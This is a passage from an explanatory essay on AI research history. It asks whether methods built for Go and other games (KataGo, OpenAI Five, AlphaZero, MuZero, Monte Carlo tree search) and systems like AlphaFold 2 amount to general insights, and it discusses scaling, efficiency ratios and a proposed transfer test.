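KataGo varied how much it searched from turn to turn. At the start of its main run, it searched 600 times on a quarter of its turns and 100 times on the rest, an average of 225. It could therefore play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that always searched 600 times, and each game gave the value network another result to learn from. The policy network needs examples from more thorough searches, so it trained only on the turns with 600. Wu compared this method with five fixed amounts of search, from 100 to 600, and it beat them all, so its advantage is unlikely to come from a weak choice of setting for the comparison.

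Forced exploration also separates exploring moves from producing training data, which AlphaZero combines. The search has to try a few visits to moves that look bad, in case one turns out to be good. KataGo then deletes most of the wasted visits from the training record so the network doesn't learn to favour bad moves.

Two of the general techniques were used before KataGo. Image-recognition researchers had already used summaries of the whole picture inside a network, and Facebook's Go program Darkforest had predicted future moves when learning from recorded games. The earlier use in image recognition makes the whole-board summary a better candidate for a general insight, though KataGo's contribution was to adapt the idea.

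Three of the general techniques (all but the variable search) made little difference early in Wu's test runs but more later. Someone who tested them for only half a day might have dismissed them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that training KataGo's later networks took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor, about thirty times the compute of the original run. The strength of today's KataGo is therefore poor evidence for the value of the 2019 techniques.

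### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is close to the opposite case, because it used an old algorithm with an enormous amount of computing power. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acted roughly 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

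OpenAI Five learned mainly by self-play with PPO, an existing algorithm whose performance depends heavily on code-level details. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the training at 770 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10²² operations. The network was 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long, on batches 50 to 150 times the size.

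Long delays between actions and their consequences make it hard to learn which of thousands of earlier actions helped. The team had expected to need something new to solve this, probably hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses long-term subgoals and then the actions to reach them. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally believed this, and that they had not been giving existing algorithms enough credit.

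PPO discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which increased the delay that halves a reward's value from 46 seconds to five minutes. In a later experiment, Berner and colleagues extended the planning horizon of a skilled version to between 6 and 12 minutes, and its results kept improving.

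People also supplied a good deal by hand:

- Fixed rules decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, controlled the courier that carries items, and chose which items to keep in reserve.
- Team members who knew the game designed extra rewards for events such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say that these were important for successful training.
- The program received about 16,000 values from the game engine at each step instead of looking at the screen.
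- It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

Training required too much computing power for a full set of ablations, so nobody knows how much each of these aids contributed. The team did make one comparison by training a new program, Rerun, from scratch using only the final design. During the ten-month project, they had repeatedly altered the network and the game settings and carried the original program over to each new version. Rerun needed 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the original.

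Rerun used the same basic algorithm as the longer run before it, with a fifth of the compute. This is a gain of at least five by the efficiency ratio, but it came from settling the design before training began. The team could not have started with Rerun, because they arrived at the final design during the longer run. Anyone comparing the compute used by two projects should check whether only one figure includes the experiments that led to the design.

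More compute could not fully replace good data either. In small-scale tests, using each piece of game experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using data only a few minutes out of date also slowed it considerably. Processing eight times as much data at once made early training only about 2.5 times as fast.

### Is "the existing method scales" a general insight?

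The definition of a general insight covers findings as well as procedures, and this finding surprised people who knew the field. Irpan (2018), an outside researcher, had thought the long games would require something besides PPO. After the first results, he raised his estimate of how much AI progress depends on hardware from about 50% to 60%. Berner and colleagues suggested that the same methods can solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams if it can run in hundreds of thousands of simulations at once. This prediction applies well beyond Dota 2 and could turn out to be false. It is consistent with Sutton's argument for methods that exploit growing computation.

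The case against counting this result as a general algorithmic insight is that it offers engineers no new algorithm. Building software to run PPO at this scale took most of OpenAI's research effort, but that work was engineering. No one tried a hierarchical method with the same budget, so PPO may have been a wasteful choice. Scaling in one game is also weak evidence about another. Alpha-beta search, for example, scaled well in chess but not in Go.

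A single success refutes the belief that games this long always require a hierarchical method. That is a useful general finding, although the hand-designed rewards shortened many of the delays between actions and rewards. The result does not establish that PPO will succeed on other long problems, and OpenAI notes that the amount of experience required can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

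### Gains that grow with compute

The best measurements of an efficiency ratio that changes with scale come from language models. Ho and colleagues estimated that training these models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later tried to trace that gain to particular changes.

They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward (OpenAI Five was built around one). The measure was loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. For each type of network, the loss followed a curve of this form:

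loss = 1.9 + A × C⁻ᵃ

C is the compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. When both reach the same loss, the efficiency ratio is therefore proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Extending the curves gives about 77 at the budgets typical of 2017.

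By contrast, the exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089, when Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made to transformers since 2017. Those improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale, and most save less than half. The combined gain was also smaller than separate tests implied. At small scale, multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. This is a reason for caution about KataGo's ninefold figure, which also comes from multiplying factors.

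At 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributes another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

These large numbers are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and LSTMs might do better with as much tuning as transformers have received. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the small-scale experimental results. The evidence that the ratio grows is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value in 2023.

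The apparent rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using one improved kind of transformer and only increased the computing budget each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while it would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed.

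Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats such effects as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. These effects also make new ideas harder to judge. The transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest tests, so a group with little compute could mistake the next important method for a minor improvement.

### The contribution of data

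Gains that compute doesn't explain are often called algorithmic progress. Beren objects to this label in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* because those gains include the effect of better training data. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, and they measured loss on one fixed collection of text, so their experiments provide little evidence about how much better data contributed.

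Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the gains from newer data and newer recipes for building language models. They took a published recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. In their largest training runs, which used 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering, for example by training a program to pick out the web pages that make models better.

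The two factors are not separate shares of a total. Multiplying them gives about 44 (12.0 × 3.7), but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement by a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years.

Patel and Han's result is compatible with the large gain from transformers, because their comparison begins in 2019, after the switch. The result may also overstate the importance of data for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. They also suggest that much of the work on model design made larger training runs possible without making small ones more efficient. They have not tested either idea at larger budgets.

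## Does the method work on problems it was not built for?

The most direct way to test whether a technique from Go is a general insight is to try it on other problems. Researchers have done this many times with Monte Carlo tree search and the programs DeepMind built around it, from AlphaGo to MuZero.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by the results of sample games that begin with it. It repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

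1. Select a path. Starting from the current position, go down the tree, using a formula to pick each move, until the next position is one the tree doesn't contain.
2. Expand the tree by adding that position.
3. Simulate the rest of the game by playing random moves to the end.
4. Update the counts of visits and wins for every move on the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The best-known selection formula is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006:

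UCT(m) = W(m) / n(m) + C × √(ln N / n(m))

Here n(m) is the number of visits to move m, W(m) is the number of wins among them, N is the number of visits to the position, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and N is 100. Move A has won 33 of its 60 visits, which gives 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83. Move B has won 4 of 10, which gives 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The search tries B next because ten visits are too few to rule it out.

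KataGo's formula also includes a policy network's probability for each move. Plain UCT lacks these probabilities and gives every unvisited move an infinite score, so on an empty Go board it must try all 361 points before repeating any.

The algorithm needs only a list of the legal moves, a way to apply them and the result at the end of the game. It doesn't need an evaluation function, which Go programmers lacked. Risi and Preuss (2020), in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, credit its invention to Rémi Coulom in 2006. It went against what most researchers had learned. Plaat recalls that his generation grew up believing that a program must check every move, because a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack. Sampling leaves some moves unchecked by design, but it worked much better in Go.

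Monte Carlo tree search was later used on other problems and worked there too. Risi and Preuss mention Pac-Man, which leaves little time for calculation, and games with hidden information. Chemists have used it to plan how to make a molecule. The search starts from the target and works backwards, and each "move" is a reaction that could have produced the current molecule from simpler ones. Researchers have also tried it with language models. Judged by its use on other problems, it is one of the clearest general insights to have come out of work on a single game.

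### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The 2016 version of AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. The value network learned to predict who would win. Both networks took hand-made Go features as input, and the search still played sample games to the end.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the sample games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the self-play loop that KataGo later used, in which training moves the network's outputs towards the search's choices and the results of the games. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

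l = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

For each position, z is the final result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move m, π(m) is its share of the visits in the search and p(m) is the probability the network gave it. The network's weights are θ, and c is a constant.

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% of its visits and the network gave them 50% each, the term is 0.69, and it falls to 0.50 when the network matches the search. The third term discourages very large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its games.

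After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It learned to read ladders surprisingly late.

The network's design accounts for much of that score. Silver and colleagues trained four versions on the same games, using either the older type of layer or residual layers, and either separate or merged policy and value networks. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and merging the networks added about another 600. Residual layers were first developed for image recognition, so part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from a general insight that originated outside Go.

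Removing human knowledge added less to AlphaGo's strength than the publicity suggested. DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but kept human games and hand-made features. In an internal tournament, the version that played Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and the final AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master, which still used human knowledge, had therefore already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points. The comparison is rough, because the programs may also have differed in training, but it suggests that greater strength was not the main benefit of starting from scratch. A method that needs no expert games is much easier to apply to a problem for which none exist.

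In October 2017, the reinforcement learning researcher Satinder Singh wrote in *A big step for AI* that the training method was new but combined familiar parts. He described the trained program as extremely limited in what it knew and could do, but he expected the method to apply to other tasks. That prediction needed a test on another problem, and DeepMind published one less than two months later.

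### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Chess was a demanding test because programs that used plain Monte Carlo tree search had played it far worse than those that used alpha-beta search. This may be because random playouts so often miss the one reply that refutes a move. Anyone who judged the search only by its results in chess would have concluded that it was specific to Go.

Chess also suits AlphaGo's type of network less well than Go does, for reasons given in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The rules of Go are the same at every point of the board and depend on neighbouring points, which matches a convolutional network's small, repeated detectors. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its row, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and games can end in draws.

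AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's training loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, after removing the parts that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one. Chess positions don't have this symmetry, so AlphaZero skipped this step in all three games. It also predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. It used the same settings for every game, except for the random noise that encourages exploration.

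In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and two draws. Stockfish had an evaluation function full of chess knowledge and many chess-specific search rules, and AlphaZero used none of these. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised processors and Stockfish on 64 ordinary processor threads. Because their compute was unequal, we can't use the match to measure exactly how much better AlphaZero's method was. But a procedure built for Go, with almost no retuning, reached at least the level of the specialist programs, which is strong evidence of transfer.

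Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search succeeded in chess once it had a network to guide it because it averages many evaluations, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search passes the most extreme value up the tree, so one large error can decide the move. They did not test this explanation by giving the same network to both kinds of search.

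AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go, by 60 games to 40, even though it did not use Go's symmetries. Extra training compute may have made up for any strength it lost by dropping them. AlphaZero played 21 million training games with 800 simulations per move, against AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million with 1,600, which is roughly twice as much search if the games were about equally long.

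### What AlphaZero and MuZero still took from the problem

The claim that AlphaZero used "no domain knowledge except the rules" is nearly true, but the system relied heavily on those rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* lists five kinds of knowledge that remained. The network's layers matched the grid of the board. The search used the rules to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The rules also shaped the input, which consisted of 17 grids of numbers for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. The usual number of legal moves determined the exploration noise, and the usual game length determined when to stop a game.

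At least one of these hardly mattered. The team had encoded chess and shogi moves according to how the pieces travel. When they used a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

MuZero removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

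s₀ = h(what the program has observed)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The first turns the board or screen into an internal state, a collection of numbers. The second takes a state and an action and predicts the immediate reward and the next state. The third gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The internal states are trained only to lead to accurate predictions of the rewards, the moves that the search ranks highest and the eventual result, so they don't have to look like real positions.

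MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. It also played 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator to search with, and scored higher than R2D2, the previous best method, on 42 of them.

| Program | What it dropped | What stayed specific to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing, as the starting point | Human games, Go features, rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, Go features | Rules, Go symmetries, search settings tuned for Go |
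| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries, nearly all game-specific settings | Rules, board and move encodings, exploration noise, length limits |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Encodings, legal moves at the current position, separate settings for board games and Atari |

The last row shows some loss of generality as well as some gain. AlphaZero used one group of settings for three board games. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and its method of scoring prediction errors and its exploration schedule also differed between the two. For chess, it looked at the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws. Most of these are sensible choices that an engineer could make in a day, but people who knew the problems still made them.

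In one case Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced such a choice with a rule. The search formula adds a value to a probability, which works only if the value lies between 0 and 1, and an Atari score can be anything. They could have entered each game's maximum score by hand. Instead, the program rescales each value Q by the lowest and highest it has met so far in the tree:

rescaled Q = (Q − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

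This is a small piece of engineering, but it carries over to any game with a score.

MuZero's tree search was less useful during play in Atari than in Go. In Go, the program kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations and already played well with one. The search may still have helped it learn. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version with no search and an older learning rule, and it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. So the whole method transferred to Atari, but its parts contributed differently there, and an ablation in Go would not have predicted this.

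### Which problems meet the conditions that made Go easy?

Go has three properties that made it convenient for an AI system and are unrelated to how hard the game is for people. A computer can simulate it exactly and with little computation, the rules determine who has won, and both players see everything, so the best move depends only on the board.

Chess and shogi share all three. Atari games nearly do, because an emulator can run them as often as necessary, the screen shows most of what matters and each game has a score. MuZero learned without being given the rules, but it needed a lot of practice. Even the version designed to need less data used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

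Problems outside games can meet the conditions too. DeepMind turned the search for faster matrix multiplication and sorting code into games for AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, and its AlphaProof works on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Video compression also meets the conditions because an encoder can process the same video many times. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues that applied MuZero to it. The program decides how much data to use for each frame and is rewarded for doing better than its own earlier attempts, which gives the task a clear win or loss that it otherwise lacks.

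Poker is easy to simulate and has a clear result, but it hides information. A good player must bluff some of the time, at a rate that opponents can't exploit, and a search for the single best move in a known position isn't designed to find that rate. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games of this kind. StarCraft also hides information, and Risi and Preuss note that self-play was not enough for AlphaStar because the range of possible strategies is so large. In chemistry, nobody can reliably calculate whether every proposed reaction will work, so a planner depends on learned guesses that only a laboratory can confirm.

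The method therefore works across a wide but limited family of problems. Much of the work of extending it is making a new problem resemble a game in which practice takes few resources and the score is clear. Risi and Preuss expected that transferring a complete solution from something like StarCraft to a very different field would be extremely difficult, and that researchers would more often recombine parts. That fits the history of tree search, which has been applied to a much wider range of problems than any program that contained it.

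### General game playing

AlphaZero's developers knew which three games they were going to try, but in general game playing, developers don't know in advance which game their program will face. The program receives the rules in a formal language and has to play well without human help. Its developers therefore can't build in knowledge of the particular game, and it is hard to tune settings for it.

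*General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of general game playing to a 1968 system by Jacques Pitrat. A standard language for describing games and an international competition have existed since 2005. The 2005 winner, ClunePlayer, built simplified models of each game to derive its own evaluation function. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, relied on Monte Carlo tree search, a natural choice for a program given only a game's rules.

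Progress on unfamiliar games was slower than on single games. In 2021 Piette and colleagues wrote that people still tended to beat programs at unfamiliar board games, which they attributed to people's ability to notice what a new game has in common with old ones. Earlier researchers had tried to give programs this ability by reusing values learned in one game to speed up learning in another. This worked on small games, for a limited set of pairs whose features the program could match.

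General game playing is a harder transfer test than the one AlphaZero faced. AlphaZero trained on chess for 9 hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games, before it was scored. A general game player gets no such preparation. AlphaZero's procedure could therefore be general and still score low in general game playing, because that test allows less learning on each new game.

### DreamerV3 and DiscoRL

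Danijar Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with one configuration on more than 150 tasks. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. It then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates, which reduces the need for real experience.

Fixed settings usually fail because tasks differ in scale. A step size that suits a reward of 1 may wreck a network that suddenly meets a reward of 1,000. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers before predicting them, using

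symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. Such devices look like routine engineering, yet they are what allows the rest of the method to work unchanged on a new problem. An insight can depend on them for its generality.

DiscoRL (2025), from Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a machine to find the learning rule, whereas people wrote the loss for AlphaZero. A second neural network produces the targets that an agent's network learns to match, and the discovery process adjusts this second network so that agents trained with it earn more reward. Oh and colleagues discovered one such rule by training agents on the 57 Atari games. It beat established methods on those games, but that alone might mean only that it fitted them. The rule also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery.

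One of those benchmarks was Procgen, a set of 16 small video games that generate new levels automatically. Luo and colleagues say it is meant to expose the gap between memorising the training levels and handling new ones. Success on Procgen makes it unlikely that the rule works only on Atari games. But the result still covers only video games, where practice is easy and there is a score, and the agents still had to learn each game.

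### A machine search for general game-playing algorithms

In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues applied the same idea to tree search in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used AlphaEvolve, with a Gemini model writing the code, to improve the search and the game knowledge separately. The search part had to be the same for every game. The knowledge part, written from each game's rules, suggested promising moves and estimated values and hidden information.

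Keeping the parts separate also let them assign credit. A mediocre search looks strong if it has an accurate evaluation function, so they compared every new search with a reference search that used identical game knowledge. The reference was PUCT, the type of search in AlphaZero and KataGo. They scored each candidate by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

amplification = (new search − PUCT) / (highest possible score − PUCT)

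If PUCT averages 0.2 on a game where the maximum is 1, a search that averages 0.4 achieves a quarter of the possible gain.

The system developed its searches on 50 games. Li and colleagues then took the searches from five independent runs and tested them on three further groups of games, against 15 established forms of Monte Carlo tree search, with 50 milliseconds per move. The first group contained 19 existing games that the system had not trained on, such as Amazons and Hanabi. The second contained 360 computer-generated games, included because the Gemini model may have read about the existing ones. In the third, trained neural networks supplied the game knowledge.

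| Games | Number | Share where the new search ranked above PUCT | Share where it ranked above plain UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Held-out games | 19 | 62.2% | 59.7% |
| Generated games | 360 | 70.4% | 59.1% |
| Games with neural networks | 17 | 52.9% | 54.2% |

The new search kept a modest advantage on new games, which is good evidence of transfer. PUCT was not always the strongest competing method, and on the generated games the new search ranked above the best-rated older method only 56.6% of the time. With neural networks, the new search and PUCT showed no clear difference, since 52.9% of 17 games has a standard error of 8 points. This setting is the closest to AlphaZero, and twenty years of human work on tree search had left little room for improvement there.

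No single idea clearly explains the improvement. The runs arrived at different designs. One explores more when a position has many legal moves and when information is hidden, and it breaks ties by value. Removing any of its four main changes lowered its results with neural networks but had mixed effects elsewhere. This design also calculates exploration noise as roughly 10 divided by the number of legal moves. That gives about 0.3 for chess, the number AlphaZero's developers set by hand, so a general rule replaced a game-specific setting.

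Li and colleagues then played their discovered programs against dedicated engines in ten classic board and card games. At medium and high strength, the engines won nearly every game. Even against the engines' easiest settings, the programs achieved meaningful scores only in Othello (32–41%). They had limited success in Go on a 9-by-9 board (at most 10%) and in chess (at most 7%).

These scores are consistent with the earlier table. In the table, every search used the same game knowledge, so the differences came from the search. Here, the specialist engines had far better knowledge of their own games. Li and colleagues conclude that a general search improves whatever evaluation it is given but cannot make up for a poor one. A search procedure can therefore be a real general insight and still lose badly to a specialist engine, so the chess result alone is not a good reason to reject it.

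### A design for a transfer test

A fair test of transfer needs a lower reference point and an upper one. Beating a weak general method may take very little, and losing to a specialist may say more about the specialist's domain knowledge than about the method. The following procedure uses both:

1. Freeze the method and its settings. A setting may vary between problems only through a rule fixed in advance, such as dividing 10 by the number of legal moves.
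2. Choose problems that nobody used during development, preferably with the help of someone outside the project. Include some that lack one of Go's conveniences, such as a game with hidden cards.
3. On each problem, run a generic baseline, which is a simple method that needs no knowledge of the problem, and a native specialist, which is the best system designed for it.
4. Give all three the same budget. If the specialist has had years of training or tuning, say so next to the result.
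5. Record the work that people did to connect the method to each problem, including the design of inputs and rewards.
6. Publish every result, including the failures.

A simple ratio then places the new method between the two reference points:

transfer ratio = (new score − baseline) / (specialist − baseline)

Suppose the baseline solves 40 puzzles out of 100, the specialist solves 80 and the new method solves 70. The ratio is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the method achieves three quarters of the specialist's advantage over the baseline without being designed for the puzzles. A ratio of 0 means the method matches the baseline, a negative ratio means it does worse, and a ratio above 1 means it beats the specialist.

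An engine would score 50% against a copy of itself. If the baseline scored nothing, the September 2026 results would therefore give a ratio against the easiest engines of at most 7/50 = 0.14 in chess, 0.20 in 9-by-9 Go and 0.82 in Othello. All three ratios would be lower if the baseline scored above zero.

MuZero's Atari results show how much the ratio depends on seemingly minor choices, such as whether to use the median or the mean. Here R2D2 is the specialist and Ape-X, an older method, is the baseline. On the median of the 57 games, where 100% is the level of a human tester, Ape-X scored 434%, R2D2 1,921% and MuZero 2,041%, which gives a ratio of 1.08. On the mean, they scored 1,696%, 4,025% and 4,999%, which gives a ratio of 1.42. A few games with enormous scores pull up the mean, so the median is the safer summary, but a list of all 57 ratios would be better than either. MuZero would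 also fail the first step of the procedure, because its developers had chosen some settings for Atari.

The ratio becomes unstable when the specialist is barely better than the baseline, because dividing by such a small difference can greatly magnify noise. It also falls as specialists improve. A method that scored 1 against the best chess program of 2017 would score less against today's, so a published ratio needs the specialist's name and version beside it.

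## When a system makes a scientific discovery, is its method new too?

When a specialised system succeeds in a science, praise for it tends to merge three contributions:

- A new scientific result is something nobody knew before, such as a way to multiply two matrices in fewer steps.
- A better tool helps people in one science do their work, as a program that predicts protein shapes does for biologists.
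- A method useful across AI improves results in unrelated fields, which makes it a general insight.

A new method, a better tool and a new scientific result can each occur without the others. Attention, the mechanism inside transformers, was a new method that came from language processing and settled no scientific question by itself. DeepMind's first AlphaFold was a better tool with little new method. It startled researchers at a protein-prediction contest in 2018, but Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* quotes the computational biologist Jinbo Xu as saying that its approach was broadly similar to that of other teams using AI. New results can also come from an existing system. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems.

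AlphaFold 2, the successor from 2020, is harder to classify because it contained many new parts.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, a contest called CASP asks teams to predict, from their amino acid sequences, the shapes of proteins that laboratories have determined but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 placed the main chain with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

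AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins and lining up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position. Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. If a mutation reverses the charge at 20, the protein is more likely to keep working if the charge at 75 reverses too. The two columns therefore change together over evolutionary time, which suggests that the residues are close even though they are 55 places apart in the chain. Earlier programs usually reduced the table to summary statistics before passing it to a network, while AlphaFold 2 works on the aligned sequences themselves.

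A stack of 48 network blocks, the Evoformer, then updates this table together with a second grid that has an entry for every pair of residues. Information passes in both directions in every block. The pair grid also has to make geometric sense. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, A and C can be at most 11 apart. The Evoformer doesn't enforce this rule. It updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains the pair. One of these updates, in simplified form, is

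change in z(i, j) = Σₖ a(i, k) × b(j, k)

where z(i, j) is the entry for residues i and j, k runs over all the residues, and a and b are learned versions of the entries for the other two sides.

The structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation, and all the pieces start at the same point. The module doesn't require the pieces to stay connected in a chain at this stage, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once. It uses invariant point attention, whose output stays the same however the whole protein is rotated.

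The system also uses recycling and self-distillation. Recycling feeds the output back through the whole network up to three more times. For self-distillation, DeepMind trained a first network on laboratory structures and used it to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences. The team kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from those predictions and 25% from laboratory structures.

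### Which parts of AlphaFold 2 mattered?

John Jumper, who led the project, put this question on a slide in his Nobel lecture, with the answer "All of it" (Jumper, 2024). The published tests support a weaker claim. Many parts contributed, but some could substitute for others, and a few added almost nothing.

The clearest results come from removing sequence databases. Accuracy is measured by GDT score, roughly the percentage of the protein that the program places correctly. Removing one large database lowered the score by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Either database alone could supply enough related sequences for most proteins. Most scores hardly changed in any of these tests, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 needs about 30 related sequences and gains little from having more than 100.

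The Evoformer's two kinds of triangle update, one using attention and the other the multiplication above, overlap in a similar way. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with either kind alone still produced accurate structures, though combining them gave more accurate ones.

Invariant point attention had attracted great interest before DeepMind published its AlphaFold paper. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had worked on the same problem, was shocked at how little accuracy fell when DeepMind removed this component. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), he argues that recycling had compensated for its absence, because accuracy dropped considerably when DeepMind removed both. He also says that removing recycling alone made almost no difference. That is doubtful, since DeepMind reported in the AlphaFold paper that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy, and a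 reader of his post raised the same objection.

*Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, concludes from the ablations that the components' individual contributions largely add up to the system's overall performance. The databases are a counterexample, since removing both reduced performance by far more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

Two parts of the contest system added little to its accuracy. One was a final adjustment using a physical model of the forces between atoms, which removed impossible bonds but did not improve the score. The other was running the main part of the network repeatedly on different samples of the aligned sequences. DeepMind later found that a single run was about as accurate and eight times faster.

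### Retraining AlphaFold 2

DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 2 network but not the code or data for training it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt both in *OpenFold* (2024). OpenFold performs the same mathematical operations as AlphaFold 2 but runs three to five times faster on most proteins, so it is clearly a better tool but not a new method. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, reports that OpenFold's mean GDT score on 90 protein sections from the 2022 contest was 73.8, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

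OpenFold's reproduction of AlphaFold 2 confirms that the published procedure works, but it was not fully independent. Training a first network for self-distillation would have cost too much, so the team used AlphaFold 2's own predictions.

The team's experiments with small training sets avoid this problem because they left out self-distillation. The team scored accuracy with lDDT, which measures how well a prediction preserves the distances between nearby atoms, up to a maximum of 1. A network trained on all the structures reached 0.83. One trained on 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the total, exceeded 0.81, and one trained on 1,000 reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 at the 2018 contest, though on different proteins.

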